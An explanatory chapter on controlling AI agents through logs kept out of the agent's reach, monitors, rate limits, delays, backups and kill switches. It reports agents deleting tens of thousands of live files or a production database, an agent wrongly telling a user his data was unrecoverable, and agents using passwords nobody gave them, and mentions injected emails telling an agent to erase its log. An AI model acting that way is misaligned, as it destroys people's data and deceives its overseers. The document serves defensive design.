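An action log lists what an agent did, in order. OWASP's *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, recommends recording enough to reconstruct an incident. The table applies the main items it recommends recording to a hypothetical deletion.

| Detail | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | Friday, 16:42:07, session 8841 | What happened before and after? |
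| Agent and user | Email assistant, acting for the manager | On whose authority did it act? |
| Model version | The version in use at 16:42 | Did an update change its behaviour? |
| Tool and target | Delete, message 1,204 | What does the firm need to restore? |
| Policy decision and approval | Allowed; no human approval | Which control let it through? |
| Outcome | Message deleted | Did the request take effect? |
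| Stated plan | "Remove duplicates" | What was the agent apparently trying to do? |

The stated plan is the least reliable item because, as OWASP warns, it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

A log of tool calls can also miss most of what happened. If an agent runs a script that deletes thousands of files, the log may contain only a single line for the script. The firm therefore also needs records from the mail server or file system, where each deletion has its own entry.

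Logs can also help explain wrong answers. OWASP recommends recording which passages a chatbot's document search adds to the model's input. If the analyst's chatbot had worked this way, the firm could have found out whether the 14.2% figure came from a document or the model made it up. The log should identify the passages without copying them, because any confidential text in the log could leak.

### Keeping the log away from the agent

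An agent can destroy its own log by accidentally deleting the folder that contains it. An attacker could also send an email that instructs the agent to delete the log. Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute for a log because its answer may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database.

OWASP recommends keeping records in storage that the agent cannot modify and where tampering can be detected. The firm could send each record to a separate server where the assistant's login can add entries but not change or delete them. The server could sign a fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the input, the output or the model version. An independent service can certify the time, so that even someone with the signing key can't backdate an entry. Signatures on individual records won't reveal that a record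 is missing, so the entries also need consecutive numbers or a second copy.

### What monitors look for

A monitor is a program that checks an agent's activity as it happens. Refused requests are among the easiest signs of trouble to detect. If an agent goes from one refused request a week to thirty in a minute, a person should investigate, because the agent may be following an attacker's instructions or its permissions may have been set wrongly.

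Other signs depend on knowing what the task normally involves. OWASP's AI Exchange suggests looking for agents that use a powerful tool where a read-only one would do, or that relax their own rate limits. The firm could also plant a fake customer file that no task requires, so that any agent opening it has strayed from its task.

The AI Exchange also recommends comparing an agent's stated plan with its tool calls, and describes a mismatch as a "high-confidence indicator" of manipulation or corrupted reasoning. The comparison is less useful for catching ordinary mistakes. If an assistant misidentifies a contract as a duplicate, its stated plan will be to delete a duplicate and its tool call will match that plan, so the monitor has to check the message itself to find the error.

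False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose the firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The monitor will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alert in a hundred will be genuine. Reviewers who tire of approval requests will probably tire of false alarms too.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

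In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The evidence is the developer's own account, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and other reports retell. The original post has since disappeared.

*«Я щось зламав»* (2026), published by the Ukrainian site Internetua, gives the fullest description. The developer had asked the agent to copy some software for analysing stock options, repair and test the copy, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions (folders that point to another location) linked to the live files. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It told the developer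 "I broke something" after it had finished deleting them.

The agent deleted live files at an average of about 468 a second. A limit of ten deletions a minute would have allowed about 17 deletions in the same 103 seconds. Some of those 17 might still have been live files, depending on where the agent started.

The limit would also have slowed the legitimate part of the job. Deleting the 7,300 unwanted files at ten a minute would take about 12 hours. A common compromise is to allow a burst, such as 200 deletions at once, and then ten a minute. Small jobs would finish without delay, and the agent would have deleted about 217 files in the 103 seconds that the accident lasted. The planned cleanup would still take nearly 12 hours unless the developer raised the limit for that job, and an allowance large enough for 7,300 deletions could have let the agent delete thousands of live files.

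The unit a limit counts is as important as the number. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on a French site for developers, the deletions came from a cleanup script the agent had written. Starting the script could take a single tool call, so a limit of ten tool calls a minute might never have applied. The AI Exchange recommends caps on tool calls and outgoing requests for each agent and session, but this kind of accident needs a cap on deleted files, enforced where the files are stored. OWASP makes a similar point about cost in its 2026 list. Invicti reports that the list now calls for spending caps as well as request limits, because one request can use a great deal of computing power.

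A speed limit also gives a monitor time to work. If a monitor had needed 30 seconds to detect the deletions and stop the script, the script would already have deleted about 14,000 live files. If a person had taken two minutes to read the alert, the script would have finished by then. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, it could delete at most 20 files in those two minutes.

### When a single action does the damage

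Rate limits don't help if an agent's first action is the harmful one. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with one request, which even a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed. A monitor could have alerted staff immediately, but only after the database was gone. The AI Exchange acknowledges that rate limits leave attacks that need only one attempt "unaffected", and the same applies to accidents.

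The rate limit OWASP suggests for its mail summariser has the same weakness. A limit of 20 sent emails an hour would stop the assistant from forwarding the whole inbox, but if the first email contains a customer's medical history, that email alone may do most of the harm.

The firm can make detection useful again by delaying requests before they take effect. It could hold outgoing mail for ten minutes and large payments until the next morning, which would give the monitor time to find a bad request while someone can still cancel it. However, some payments are urgent. For example, a customer with a hole in the roof may need the builder paid today. The delay also helps only if a monitor or a person checks the requests while they wait.

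### Getting the data back

Deleted data is often easy to recover if the firm prepared for it. Versioned storage keeps earlier copies of a file whenever something changes or deletes it. Delayed deletion hides an item and permanently removes it only after a set period, such as the 48 hours Railway's dashboard allowed. Both can restore a file within minutes, but only if someone notices the loss before the period ends. For example, a recycle bin that empties after 30 days can't restore a contract if nobody looks for it until six weeks after it was deleted.

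An agent must not be able to delete the older copies. In the September case, the project used Git, but the agent's script also destroyed the stored copies and history that Git needed. Internetua reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. Cross reported that William Baude was luckier with his lecture notes because Dropbox kept the old versions outside Claude's reach.

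Keeping backups on a remote server isn't enough if the email assistant's login can also delete them, because one mistaken command could remove both the original data and the backups. The firm should use a separate login for backups and keep it out of any file the assistant can read, since agents sometimes find and use passwords that nobody gave them.

The agent that caused the damage shouldn't be in charge of the recovery. When Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's home directory in August 2026, it was trying to undo an earlier error, according to Tom's Hardware. A model that has misidentified files may misidentify them again during the repair. It is safer to stop the agent, save the logs, and have a person restore the files with an ordinary recovery program.

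Some actions can't be fully undone. The firm can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't make the recipient forget the first one. It can ask a builder to return a payment, but the builder may refuse or have spent the money. For actions like these, the firm has to rely more on permissions, approval and delay.

### A backup that didn't work

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The season was weeks from its premiere on 22 November, and the broadcaster, TV4, moved it to 2027 (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). *Aftonbladet* reported that hundreds of days of work were lost, according to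 Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026).

TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4's finding is better evidence than anonymous claims, so the case shouldn't count as an example of an agent going wrong. However, neither *Gizmodo*'s nor *TVBEurope*'s account includes technical records that would settle the matter.

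The incident is still a useful example of failed recovery, because TV4 agrees that the backup didn't work. The raw footage survived, so the editors could remake the season, but they had to start from the beginning. A working backup would have saved most of the time they spent re-editing, whether a person or an agent had deleted the files.

A backup can fail for months without anyone noticing, because nobody needs it until something goes wrong. The only convincing test is to restore something. The insurance firm could pick some contracts at random each month, restore them to a separate mailbox and check that they open. If a backup breaks on a random day, the firm will be unprotected for an average of about 15 days before it finds out if it tests monthly, or about six months if it tests yearly.

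How much the firm can recover also depends on the age of its latest good backup. If it backs up the mailbox every night and the assistant deletes the mailbox at 16:42, the firm can recover yesterday's mail but may lose everything that arrived today.

### Who can stop the agent

The AI Exchange recommends a kill switch that the agent can't control and that halts it immediately, whatever it is doing. Typing "stop" into the chat doesn't meet this standard, because the model has to read the message and act on it. A proper stop control works on the systems around the model by ending the agent's processes, cancelling its login or cutting off its tools.

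Ending the conversation may not stop everything the agent has started. A cleanup script, for example, can keep deleting files after the model has stopped producing text, so the stop control has to end the script too. Cancelling a login can also take time if the mail server keeps accepting a token until it expires. The firm should measure this delay on a test mailbox.

The AI Exchange gives the switch to "operators" and leaves each organisation to decide who they are. In the insurance firm, the manager may be the first to see messages disappear, and thousands more could be lost while waiting for the IT department. It makes sense to let anyone who supervises the assistant stop it, but to let fewer people restart it, because a mistaken stop usually just wastes some time and a mistaken restart can repeat the accident. OWASP recommends finding and removing the cause, then checking that the agent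 is safe, before switching it back on.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can itself do harm. If the agent has paid a builder but not recorded the payment, another agent could pay the builder again. For less urgent problems, the firm could remove the agent's ability to change anything but let it keep reading and reporting.

### Testing again when the model changes

An assistant can start making new mistakes even if the firm changes nothing, because the supplier may update the model. Continuous validation means running the same tests repeatedly and comparing the results. The AI Exchange recommends doing this before each deployment and, where the risk justifies it, at intervals afterwards. If the results get worse, the firm can return to the previous model version, limit the assistant to safer tasks or switch it off.

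For the email assistant, the firm could prepare a copy of a mailbox in which it knows where every message belongs. The copy should include requests that the assistant should question and contracts that look like duplicates. The firm should keep the correct answers where the assistant can't see or change them.

The model can also change during a task. In August 2026, Claude deleted the 700 GB home directory of a developer who was testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, which may have contributed. A firm that tests only the model it chose won't know how the replacement behaves. Firms should test both models, record the model version with every action, and run the tests where a mistake can't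 affect real files.

Small tests can miss large changes. Suppose an update raises the share of misfiled messages from 2% to 5%. With 200 test messages, the firm would expect four errors before the update and ten after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 messages, it would expect 40 and 100, a difference that would be hard to dismiss as chance.

A destructive mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks would probably not show up even in 2,000 tests.
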